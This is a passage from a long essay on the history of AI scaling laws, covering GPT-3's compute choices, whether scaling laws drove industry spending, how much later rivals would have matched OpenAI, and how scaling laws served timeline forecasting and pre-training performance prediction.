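The error also made the model more expensive to use, because the computation needed to generate each token grows with the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues estimate that generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. A model with 41 billion parameters would need about a quarter of that. Over millions of users, this saving matters far more than the cost of training.

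On this one decision, OpenAI would have got more for its money by following the older habit than by following the equations. Using as much text as T5 with GPT-3's computing budget would have meant a 52-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, which is almost exactly the optimum by DeepMind's equation. OpenAI had collected only about 500 billion tokens, though, so it would have had to go through them twice or find more.

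### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* summarises a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. One compared the work to experiments at large particle accelerators, because it needed so many people with different skills.

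GPT-3 impressed researchers, but that did not guarantee that organisations would spend more on scaling. Soon after its release, Gwern, one of the most enthusiastic believers in scale, wrote in the essay *Scaling hypothesis* that it was unlikely many organisations would change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Gwern pointed out that they could afford to, since GPT-3 was expensive for a deep learning project but cheap by the standards of business, government or the military.

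That prediction held for about two and a half years. Hao reports that GPT-3 led researchers at several large companies to ask for more compute, but their leaders mostly held back until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. She adds that even in Silicon Valley, nobody else put huge sums into scaling before then, and she attributes OpenAI's exceptional funding to its wealthy founders, its ideology and Altman's skill at raising money. These are alternative explanations for the investment that don't depend on scaling laws.

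The scaling-law equations were public from January 2020, and GPT-3, an expensive demonstration that they worked, followed in May. Most executives with the money to act on them did so only in the months after ChatGPT became popular. That delay is as close to an experiment as this history offers. It suggests that they had held back because they doubted anyone would pay for such models, which scaling laws do not predict.

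ChatGPT did depend on the earlier work. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book, Hao writes that scaling laws, code generation and learning from human feedback all began as AI safety work and together made OpenAI's language models so compelling. So scaling laws probably contributed to the boom, as one of the advances behind ChatGPT, which started it.

GPT-3 had a quicker effect on funding for AI safety research. According to estimates in the same chapter, partly compiled by a member of the effective altruism movement, the movement's funding for this research exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. Hao attributes the rise partly to the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which made the danger seem more urgent, and partly to two very rich donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder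 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### Who gives scaling laws as a reason to spend?

The blogger henryaj makes the strongest statement of the causal claim in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, arguing that scaling laws "derisked" training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars and that without them there would have been "no appetite for this". The post cites no investor who says so, and henryaj admits that the counterfactual is unknown.

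Executives who build the models do cite scaling laws as a reason to spend more. In a 2023 interview with the venture capital firm a16z, Amodei said that the most expensive models then cost about $100 million to train, that several companies would probably train $1 billion models in the next year, and that 2025 might bring a $10 billion model. He added that "if the scaling laws continue, there's going to be a huge increase in capabilities". In a later interview, reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are in development*, he projected costs of up to $100 billion. He thought that by the time models cost that much, with better algorithms and chips, there was a good chance they would be "better than most humans at most things".

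The argument had reached the people who design data centres by 2024. The Hot Chips slides describe the returns to scale as "predictable and extrapolative (!!!)" and then discuss what this implies for infrastructure. They draw on OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the 2023 successor to GPT-3. That report has a section on predictable scaling. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examines the physical limits to scaling. It found that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, over 600,000 times GPT-3's, will probably be feasible by 2030 if developers are willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

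These arguments all come from people who sell or study scaling. Investors tend to give other reasons. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and one of Anthropic's first investors, told Big Technology that an investor at that stage has "essentially no data" and has to decide based on the people, so he backed Amodei rather than the concept. Amodei says he pitched Anthropic as able to build leading models at a tenth of the cost, and that investors responded to "capital efficiency". By mid-2025 he had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google.

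Investors may also have assumed the scaling argument was right, since a promise to build leading models cheaply is worth little unless models keep improving. The founders believed they would. Jack Clark told Big Technology that Anthropic's early days felt inevitable from the inside, because "We've done scaling laws. We could see the path to the models getting good."

Anthropic is therefore the clearest case of scaling laws leading to new spending before ChatGPT. Its founders had measured the curves and started the company partly because they trusted them. Many of its early investors, who were among those most willing to fund scaling before late 2022, shared the founders' concerns about safety. Bankman-Fried, whom Amodei describes as bullish on AI and interested in safety, reportedly invested $500 million from FTX.

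### The spending of 2026

Spending has since grown far beyond the cost of GPT-3. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a 2026 Tom's Hardware article. The 2026 total is on the order of ten thousand times the cost of the GPT-3 project. It includes ordinary cloud computing and the companies' other capital investment, but most of the increase is for AI.

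Commercial success explains much of this spending without any scaling law. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Reuters had reported in August, also citing a source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies' annualised revenue totals about $135 billion, nearly a fifth of what the four giants plan to invest. An executive who has seen revenue triple in a year can justify building ahead of demand by extending that trend, without considering how a model's loss falls with scale. Companies will also use many of the new chips to serve existing customers rather than to train new models.

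The case that scaling laws drove spending is strongest for the remaining gap between revenue and investment, which reflects expectations about future AI. Demand alone would lead a company to buy chips for running today's models, but the company needs some belief that larger models will be better to justify a training run ten times more expensive than the last. By 2026, though, executives could get that belief from experience, since they had seen GPT-4 outdo its predecessors and customers pay for the difference. Competition also kept companies spending, because none could safely stop while the others continued.

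Commercial success and rivalry probably account for most of the spending of 2026, and belief in scaling for a minority of it, mostly the money spent on training ever larger models. This is a rough judgement, because no company has published how much of its spending it attributes to each reason. Even that minority does not necessarily depend on the 2020 equations. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer pointed out to Amodei that developers now also scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and getting rewards, and that nobody has published a scaling law for it comparable to the earlier ones. Companies are paying for it anyway, based on private measurements or results they have already seen.

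## Would others have done the same, and how much later?

If Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei had spent 2019 on something else, other groups would still have had Baidu's published curves, the Transformer and better chips every few years. Some laboratory would almost certainly have measured a scaling law for compute and trained a model on GPT-3's scale eventually. The equations would probably have come less than a year later than they did. The training run could have come six months to two years later, because few organisations could pay for one and fewer expected it to work.

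### How often people make the same discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that people had made independently. Famous examples include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both worked out. Sometimes only hours separate the inventors. The writer Brian Potter, quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), recounts that Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours.

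The sociologist Robert Merton proposed in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", where a multiple is a discovery that several people make independently. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes this claim and gives the example of Henry Cavendish. Many of his findings were unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them. If Merton is right, removing one team usually delays a discovery only until the next team makes it. When two teams finish within months of each other, the gap between them is a reasonable first guess at the delay.

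But a list of coincidences can't show how common coincidences are, as the economist Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, where he reviews several attempts to count them. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies a risk of roughly 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one team working on them independently. If a discoverer drops an idea and the chance of someone else publishing it is 2–3% a year, it will more likely than not stay unpublished for the next twenty years.

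Those figures are for typical research, and scaling laws were a more attractive target than most. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if an important idea has a 10% chance each year of being found by someone else, the chance that nobody else finds it within twenty years falls to 12%. This may explain why, according to the legal scholar Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, almost all of several hundred significant technologies were each invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, while at most 0.02% of ordinary American patent applications led to a dispute over who was first. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, analysed over 40 million articles and also found support for Merton's main argument, but the distribution of multiple discoveries had a long tail that doesn't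 fit his simpler statistical model.

Even if others had a 10% chance each year of doing the same, the typical wait would be six or seven years. A typical wait of about one year requires a yearly chance of around 50%. The near-misses of 2019 make that rate believable for finding the equations, but it is much less obvious for deciding to spend tens of millions of dollars on one model.

Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those that turn out to be important but don't look it beforehand, since few people are working on them. The dispute over scaling is largely about whether it was that kind of idea in 2019. A smooth curve of loss against compute was interesting to anyone who trained language models, but only someone who thought that lower loss would bring general abilities had reason to see it as one of the most important results in the field.

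Merton attached conditions to his own theory in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He notes that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many people tried and failed. If the number of people working on a problem shrinks enough, he argues, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He also observes that scientists have often published a finding that nobody noticed until someone else made it again, so a repeated discovery can still be useful. Baidu's 2017 paper fits this description fairly well. It was public for two years, but the idea spread widely only after OpenAI measured the effect again on a larger scale.

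Merton describes a scientific genius as someone whose discoveries would all have been made eventually, but by many other people. Something similar may be true of the OpenAI team. Baidu's researchers had the learning curves, the MIT researchers had a joint equation, and engineers at Google and Nvidia knew how to train larger models. Amodei's group had some version of all three in one company, and was expecting a supercomputer.

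### The case for a short delay

For the equations, the evidence is mostly the dates of similar work. Baidu published its power law in December 2017, and MIT researchers published their joint equation in September 2019. In October 2019 the Google team behind T5 compared training for longer, using larger batches, building a bigger model and combining several models as ways to use four times as much compute. All of them helped, and a bigger model generally helped a little more than longer training alone. The team did not fit a power law, but it was asking the question that Kaplan and colleagues answered in January 2020.

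Researchers have also come to expect that someone else is likely to be making the same discovery. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1970) reports on 264 discoveries made independently by more than one scientist, which he examined with Elinor Barber. The discoverers or their allies fought hard over priority in 92% of the cases from before 1700, but in only 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. He thinks the disputes declined because scientists had become more aware that others were likely to be making the same discovery. The footnote in which Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge the MIT paper is a modern example of this awareness.

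Other companies were also building large models before they could have read the scaling paper:

- **August 2019**: Nvidia announces Megatron-LM, with 8.3 billion parameters.
- **October 2019**: Google presents T5, with 11 billion.
- **January 2020**: Google presents Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion.
- **February 2020**: Microsoft announces Turing-NLG, with 17 billion.

These companies had their own reasons to keep building larger models. Nvidia sells the chips, and a model that needed hundreds of them was a good advertisement. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG together with software for training models across many chips. Google wanted better language systems for its products, and the Meena team found that the lower a model's loss, the more sensible and specific people judged its replies to be. This gave Google a reason to keep lowering the loss that didn't depend on OpenAI's equations.

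By a rough extrapolation, these companies would have built a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, eight to sixteen months later than OpenAI did. The largest language models grew about elevenfold in a year, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to Turing-NLG's 17 billion in February 2020. At that rate, someone would have reached 175 billion around the end of January 2021. Growth from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG was slower, about fourfold a year, and at that rate the same size would have come in autumn 2021. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a 530-billion-parameter model that October.

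Parameter counts overstate the gap, though, because OpenAI's mistaken rule made GPT-3 unusually large for its compute. The older habit would have given it 52 billion parameters, a size that the two growth rates reach two months and six months after GPT-3. So the trend in size is compatible with a delay of two to sixteen months.

This extrapolation assumes that other companies would have kept building larger models without an example to follow, but they already had GPT-2. Megatron-LM enlarged GPT-2's design, so part of the trend that supposedly makes OpenAI replaceable began at OpenAI. The extrapolation is a fair guide to what would have happened without the scaling laws and GPT-3, but it is too optimistic about what would have happened without Amodei's group from 2016 onwards, because the group had helped to make GPT-2.

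### The case for a long delay

Baidu's paper appeared twenty-five months before OpenAI's, and in that time nobody used Baidu's curves to justify a very large language model. If the published power law had been enough, Baidu, Google or Facebook could have acted on it in 2018. The gap slightly overstates the hesitation, because the Transformer was only six months old when Baidu's paper appeared, and language models that could be adapted to many tasks became popular only in the second half of 2018. It is perhaps fairer to count from October 2018, when Google presented BERT, which still leaves nineteen months until GPT-3.

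The usual explanation is that few researchers believed scale would lead to general abilities. In comments written soon after GPT-3 came out, Gwern compared how seriously the main laboratories took this idea. In Gwern's account, Google Brain, Google's main AI research group at the time, was too focused on practical, short-term work to spend heavily on a speculative idea. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thought researchers would have to invent a counterpart to each part of the human brain, one at a time, to reach general AI. OpenAI lacked DeepMind's funding and staff and could not have won by the same method, so it bet that simple designs would become capable if they were large enough.

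Gwern thought competitors could copy GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". This is an outsider's reading of other people's beliefs, from someone who had bet on scale and was enjoying being right, but it fits the spending record. AlphaGo Zero's training run shows that in 2017 DeepMind could already afford something close to GPT-3, but it used the compute for Go.

Other participants in the same discussion saw less difference between the laboratories. One pointed out that Google had needed only half a year to build a model about eight times larger than GPT-2, had concluded that size was key to progress, and might well present a trillion-parameter model within the year. In January 2021 Google described the Switch Transformer, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only a small fraction of them for any one token. About two years after the first comments, Gwern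 agreed that both Google Brain and DeepMind had moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020.

There is some historical evidence that capable groups can miss what others have found. Clancy discusses a study of the First World War, which cut scientists on one side off from the journals and conferences of the other. The subjects of their papers drifted further apart with each year of the war. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed quite different specialities during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and found after the Soviet Union opened up that its mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. The AI laboratories of 2019 were less isolated because they read one another's papers, but a laboratory that is sure general AI needs a different approach may still learn little from a rival's scaling curve.

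The OpenAI team's motives could matter here. In an online debate about whether safety researchers speed up AI, one participant argued that people worried about AI risk had done only a small share of all the work on making AI more capable, but a much larger share of the work by people who expected general AI soon. Most machine learning researchers did not take that prospect seriously, so safety-minded people ended up helping to found the laboratories that did. Another replied that founding those laboratories should count as work on making AI more capable, which would make the safety community's share of the past decade's total very significant.

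If this is right, there would have been many fewer people willing to bet on scale without the safety-motivated researchers. But the argument is not quantitative, and some of the firmest believers in scale did not come to that view through concern about safety. Sutskever was one, and around 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted from the growth of computing power that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s.

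### How quickly others followed GPT-3

Other laboratories matched GPT-3's size within about a year and a half, and the table lists some of the models they announced. Parameter counts do not measure quality, and Huawei trained its model on much less text than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Announced | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | PanGu-α | 200 billion | April 2021 | 11 |
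| Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | October 2021 | 17 |
| DeepMind | Gopher | 280 billion | December 2021 | 19 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | December 2021 | 19 |
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | February 2022 | 21 |
| Google | PaLM | 540 billion | April 2022 | 23 |

DeepMind was faster than its announcement dates suggest. *Scaling Language Models* reports that DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI presented GPT-3, and published a year later. Collecting text, writing the software and reserving the chips for such a run takes months, so DeepMind must have started preparing almost as soon as it read the GPT-3 paper, or earlier. Gwern, who had doubted that DeepMind would bet on scale, later judged that it had changed course fairly quickly.

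EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. One of them, Connor Leahy, had earlier trained his own version of GPT-2. The group had to rely on donated computing, and after 19 months its largest model was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The volunteers had learned the method from published papers, so a shortage of chips was what held them back. For a company that already had the chips, the technical lag was probably six months to a year.

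That is the time it takes to copy a success. Every group in the table could read the GPT-3 paper, which describes the model's design and training text and shows that the result was worth having. A laboratory deciding without this evidence would have taken longer, but the followers' speed is weak evidence of how much longer.

Baidu's history is the best evidence that knowing the equations was not enough. It had money and plenty of chips, yet it did not announce a model larger than GPT-3 until four years after its paper and nineteen months after GPT-3. The loss of its Californian laboratory explains part of the delay, but Baidu knew about the result because it had paid for the research. None of the Chinese models came before GPT-3, which is consistent with Hao's view that Chinese companies would not have started building such large models on their own.

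Google's case is harder to judge. By Hao's account, its leaders held back on language models until ChatGPT appeared, and even Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, could not persuade them to invest much more after GPT-3. Yet seven months before ChatGPT, Google presented PaLM, which had used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. Google was therefore willing to train large models, even if it held back in other ways. It showed a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not released it as a general public product when ChatGPT came out. Gwern similarly wrote in 2022 that Google's laboratories had come round to scaling but seemed unable to release products, while their researchers left for start-ups.

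One of those start-ups, Character.AI, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. Daniel De Freitas, who had led work on Meena, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, founded it in 2021 after leaving Google. GPT-3 may have helped them raise money, but they had been building chatbots at Google before it existed.

### Published estimates of the delay

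Very few people have put a number on the delay, and those who have estimated different things. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic who has supported teams at AI Safety Camp, a training programme, guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years". He attributes most of that to Amodei's circle, which he says removed the main obstacles by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then competing through Anthropic.

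His guess therefore covers the founding of OpenAI, several generations of models, Microsoft's money and a second company. It also covers a commercial product, which needed training on human feedback and a company willing to release it. Scaling equations are only a small part of this, and isolating their effect would require a separate estimate.

Ellen is right that no other company had trained a language model with nearly as much compute as GPT-3 by mid-2020, and that Google's executives moved slowly. His claim that Google avoided training on copyrighted text is doubtful, because Google trained T5 on a crawl of the public web. Character.AI is evidence against the longer end of his estimate, if its founders would have left Google anyway. A delay of "a few years" is still defensible for a world without OpenAI, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 influenced nearly every later project. It seems too long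 for a world in which OpenAI existed but lacked the scaling laws.

The delay is longer in an imagined history written to challenge the idea that AI would have developed more safely if nobody had worried about superintelligence. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist in this story. Cloud companies quietly start selling models a little better than GPT-2 in 2021 and use them for customer service and purchasing. Nobody seriously tries to scale them up until 2025, when hobbyists' results attract attention and the largest models reach the training compute of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Models the size of GPT-4 follow in 2026. Both steps come about three years later than they did in reality.

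The imagined world then catches up. Chips have kept improving, so a model like GPT-4 costs a few million dollars to train instead of a hundred million, and large companies can pay for the next steps without asking investors for money. The three-year lag in 2025 has mostly closed by 2028, so the length of the delay depends on when one measures it. The author calls the story "fictional evidence" and does not claim that it proves anything. It also removes far more than the scaling laws, so three years is better read as one writer's upper estimate of the whole safety movement's effect.

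A reader of the story gave a much lower figure, guessing that progress in 2025 would be behind "perhaps by 6 months to a year" if Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the best-known early writers on AI risk, had never existed. The reader argued that thinking computers were already a standard topic in films and introductory philosophy classes, and that many technical people would have tried to build them with whatever tools they had. The author replied that people wrongly treat technology as predetermined, noting that solar power languished for a couple of decades in the 1970s and 1980s when there was little excitement or demand for it.

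The example of solar power is useful but imperfect, because solar panels had to compete with cheap fuel, whereas language models were improving every few months and already had uses in search and translation. Google began using BERT in its search engine in late 2019. Language models would very likely have attracted some money anyway, but it is unclear how soon a company would have bet much more on them than its existing products justified.

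### Estimates for each step

The timing depends mainly on how willing other laboratories were to train a model on GPT-3's scale, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose six organisations had enough chips in 2020: Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, Facebook and Baidu. If each had a one-in-five chance per year of training such a model without OpenAI's example, there would be an even chance of one within six months. If each had a one-in-twenty chance, an even chance would take two and a quarter years. The six probably had similar doubts, which makes a long wait more likely than if they had decided independently, as the calculation assumes.

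The truth is probably between these cases. Microsoft and Google were already increasing the size of their models, which is evidence against one in twenty. Baidu's inaction and DeepMind's preference for other methods are evidence against one in five. The same training run also needed fewer chips each year, so a company needed a little less conviction to attempt it. Nvidia's A100, announced in May 2020, could do about two and a half times as many low-precision operations per second as the V100. A delay much longer than two years would have required several rich companies to ignore both their own results and the falling price of training.

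The table gives an estimate for each of the four steps. The ranges are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements. They are for a scenario in which the safety-motivated researchers at OpenAI did none of this work from early 2019 onwards, and everyone else, including Radford and Sutskever, stayed where they were. The delays should not be added together, because a laboratory could have made the bet without first having the equations.

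| Step | Nearest rival | Main evidence | Estimated delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the power law | Baidu | Baidu had published it in 2017 | None | High |
| Joining the quantities | The MIT researchers, then Google or DeepMind | MIT's equation for data and size; the T5 team's tests of how to use more compute | 3 to 12 months | Medium |
| Making the bet | Google, DeepMind, Microsoft with Nvidia, or the rest of OpenAI | Models were already growing quickly, but Baidu had the curves and waited | 6 months to 2 years | Low |
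| Publishing | Google, DeepMind or MIT | Baidu and MIT had published; GPT-3's smaller versions revealed the trend | 0 to 6 months if GPT-3 still came out | Medium |

The estimate for joining the quantities refers to a measured law for compute on Transformers. OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text came from flaws in the team's experiments, so other researchers might never have produced it. Clancy compares scientific knowledge to a tree with a robust trunk but branches and twigs that could easily have grown elsewhere, and the mistaken rule seems to be one of the twigs.

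The estimate for publishing depends heavily on GPT-3. Brown and colleagues reported results for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions, so a careful reader could have plotted the curve from their paper alone. If OpenAI had kept both the equations and GPT-3 secret, other laboratories would have had to make the bet without them, and the delay would have been closer to the range for making that bet.

Internal records from rival laboratories could change the estimates most. If DeepMind had approved a very large language model before May 2020, or Microsoft had already planned a successor to Turing-NLG on GPT-3's scale, the delay for the bet would fall to the bottom of its range or below it. If executives had rejected such proposals and approved them only after seeing GPT-3, the delay would move towards two years or more. An unpublished compute curve from 2019 at Google would shorten the estimated delay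 for the equations. Removing Amodei and his colleagues starting in 2016 instead of 2019 would lengthen the delay for the bet, because Nvidia would not have had the same GPT-2 to enlarge and Microsoft might not have had the same reason to invest.

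## What did scaling laws give to safety forecasting?

Anthropic's founders say forecasting was one reason for the scaling work at OpenAI. People have since used scaling laws to estimate when very powerful AI will arrive, predict a model's performance before training it, decide which models need extra checks, and measure how well safety methods hold up as AI improves. The 2020 papers contributed most to predicting the results of training runs, which developers also wanted to do for commercial reasons. They contributed much less to predicting which dangerous abilities a new model will have, the forecast that safety work most needs.

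### Estimating when powerful AI will arrive

The best-known timeline forecast to use scaling laws is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train it as

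operations = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

Here *F* is the number of operations the model performs while taking in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, based on the human brain. *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴ if the model has the same ratio of compute to parameters as existing networks. *H* is the horizon length, the seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. *K* × *P*^α is how many stretches of experience of that length the model needs, and Cotra took it from scaling laws. In the discussion of her later *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she says she set α at 0.8, "based significantly on results from Kaplan et al 2020".

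According to a summary by Epoch AI, Cotra gave 65% of the weight in her forecast to versions of this formula with short, medium and long horizons, and 10% to a version with far fewer parameters. She gave the rest to the compute a human brain performs while growing up, the compute performed over all of evolution, and the chance that every estimate was too low. After adding trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms, she estimated a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050.

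The 2020 papers made a fairly small difference to these dates. Without them, Cotra could have used Baidu's measurements, which imply that data should grow as model size to the power of about 1.45. If the two rules agree at GPT-3's size, Baidu's rule would require about 130 times as much data for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which adds roughly four years at the growth in compute that Cotra expected. DeepMind's 2022 correction, which makes α equal to 1, adds about one year. By comparison, the horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty, ranged over a factor of a billion.

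Her largest error was probably her estimate of algorithmic progress, which scaling laws don't cover because they describe what happens when compute grows and the method stays the same. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, finds that she was close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was nearer 200%. She had relied mainly on an OpenAI study of image classifiers and assumed that progress on transformative AI would be slower. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into a successor to her model, and its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

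Cotra's original date could still turn out to be right, since transformative AI has not arrived. Astral Codex Ten calls that date implausible because most people in the current debate expect such AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra revised her own forecast fairly soon, and her 2022 update gave a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She changed it partly because AI had progressed faster than she expected and partly because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative.

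People used Cotra's forecast. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which she released it, and one reader there says that all discussion of timelines should start from her framework. This reader expected powerful AI much sooner than Cotra did, and used her model by changing its inputs. Changing the inputs showed people which assumption they disagreed about, which was probably the model's main benefit to safety work. The forecast may also have done harm if it persuaded people that they had until the 2050s.

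Other forecasters relied on scaling laws more directly. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) uses them to extrapolate how well language models predict text until they reach roughly human level. Epoch AI developed a similar method, arguing that Cotra's model had too many free variables. These methods need both a law for loss and an assumption about how low the loss must be before a model can do a person's work.

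### Why the same data supported long timelines

Between about 2018 and 2021, some people concluded from public data on scaling that powerful AI was far away. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. If that continued, a training run would cost around a trillion dollars by 2025, which no company could pay. They expected that unless general AI arrived first, progress would stall and an "AI winter", a period of little funding or interest, would follow.

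The arithmetic behind doubts that scaling could continue was sound. A run that cost $10 million in 2020 would cost about $2 trillion in 2025 if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months and chips got no cheaper. It would still cost about $500 billion if the price of compute halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed. The 2020 papers gave another reason for doubt, since their law implied that ten times the compute would cut the loss by only about 11%. Someone could accept every equation in those papers and still expect the money to run out before AI became very capable.

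The argument failed mainly because it assumed that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months. Compute was doubling roughly every six to ten months, so costs rose far more slowly. Epoch AI found evidence that the 3.4-month trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. Better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for the same result, and DeepMind's correction of the 2020 rule helped a little too.

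People who expected powerful AI soon therefore also had to believe that companies would keep paying for scaling and that a lower loss would bring general abilities. Neither belief follows from the scaling laws, so publishing the laws could not have settled the debate about timelines.

### Predicting a model before training it

The clearest success came with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to small models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, using the equation with a floor that Henighan and colleagues had used in October 2020. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any partial results from it, the team very accurately predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which they had kept out of the training data.

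The team then tried to predict something closer to a useful skill. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model's pass rate is the share of its attempts at a problem that work. The team found that

average of −log(pass rate) = *a* × (compute)^(−*k*)

for a subset of the problems, where *a* and *k* are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts and *k* is 0.2. (This value is invented for illustration.) With a thousand times the compute, the formula gives a pass rate of about 47%. A smooth curve in the logarithm can therefore become a large jump in the skill itself, and the team could forecast such jumps.

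Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance on all but the 15 hardest HumanEval coding problems, sorted into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. But the method only works for problems that every model in the comparison can solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because if small models never succeed, there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It could therefore fail to predict a new dangerous ability.

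Some trends also reverse. Larger models had been doing worse on a reasoning task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 did much better, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction. The GPT-4 Technical Report also contains no advance forecast for the result that drew the most attention, GPT-4's score near the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored near the bottom 10%.

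This use depended directly on the 2020 papers, although another group would probably have published a compute law within a year, well before OpenAI trained GPT-4. It mainly served engineering. OpenAI explained that developers cannot tune a very large run by trial and error, so they need methods that behave predictably at every size. The company also wrote that predicting abilities is important for safety, and hoped that registering forecasts before training would become a common goal. But in the same report it withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could see that the forecast had worked, but they could not use it to predict GPT-4's successor.

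### Loss is predictable, specific abilities are not

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the main limit on using scaling laws for safety. It argues that a large model's general performance improves smoothly with scale, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Similarly, the average temperature of a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. The paper came from Anthropic, and its co-authors included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who had helped to find the scaling laws.

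GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right. A model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, every version of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Google's programming models made almost no progress over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of the test problems at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

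OpenAI's later method suggests that some of these jumps are more predictable than they look. If a model with 6 billion parameters gets between 0.5% and 1% of the sums right, fitting the formula for pass rates to that figure and to the 8% at 13 billion gives a forecast of roughly 70% to 80% for GPT-3, close to the true result. This calculation was made with hindsight from two points, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have done it in 2020. It also starts from a model that had already begun to succeed. The smaller models alone would have given a forecaster almost nothing to work with.

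Forecasters can also miss abilities that nobody thinks to test. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they believe nobody should give to such models. As the models grew, they approached the accuracy of COMPAS, software made for this purpose. They also became more likely to wrongly predict that Black defendants would reoffend, relative to white ones. Nobody had designed the models to do this, and a curve of their loss would not have revealed it.

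Scaling laws help investors more than they help people planning for safety. An investor can accept uncertainty about individual skills if the model will be better on average, but for safety, one harmful skill can matter more than the average. Ganguli and colleagues write that scaling laws "de-risk investments". The researcher Sam Bowman, quoted by Willison (2023), called the measures that scaling laws predict "coarse-but-useful". He described the laws as a powerful tool for driving investment because a team could propose an expensive project with reasonable confidence that it would succeed.

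### Rules triggered by training compute

Training compute is convenient to regulate because a developer can estimate it before a run starts, when there is no model to test. Several companies and governments have therefore written rules that apply above a certain amount of compute.

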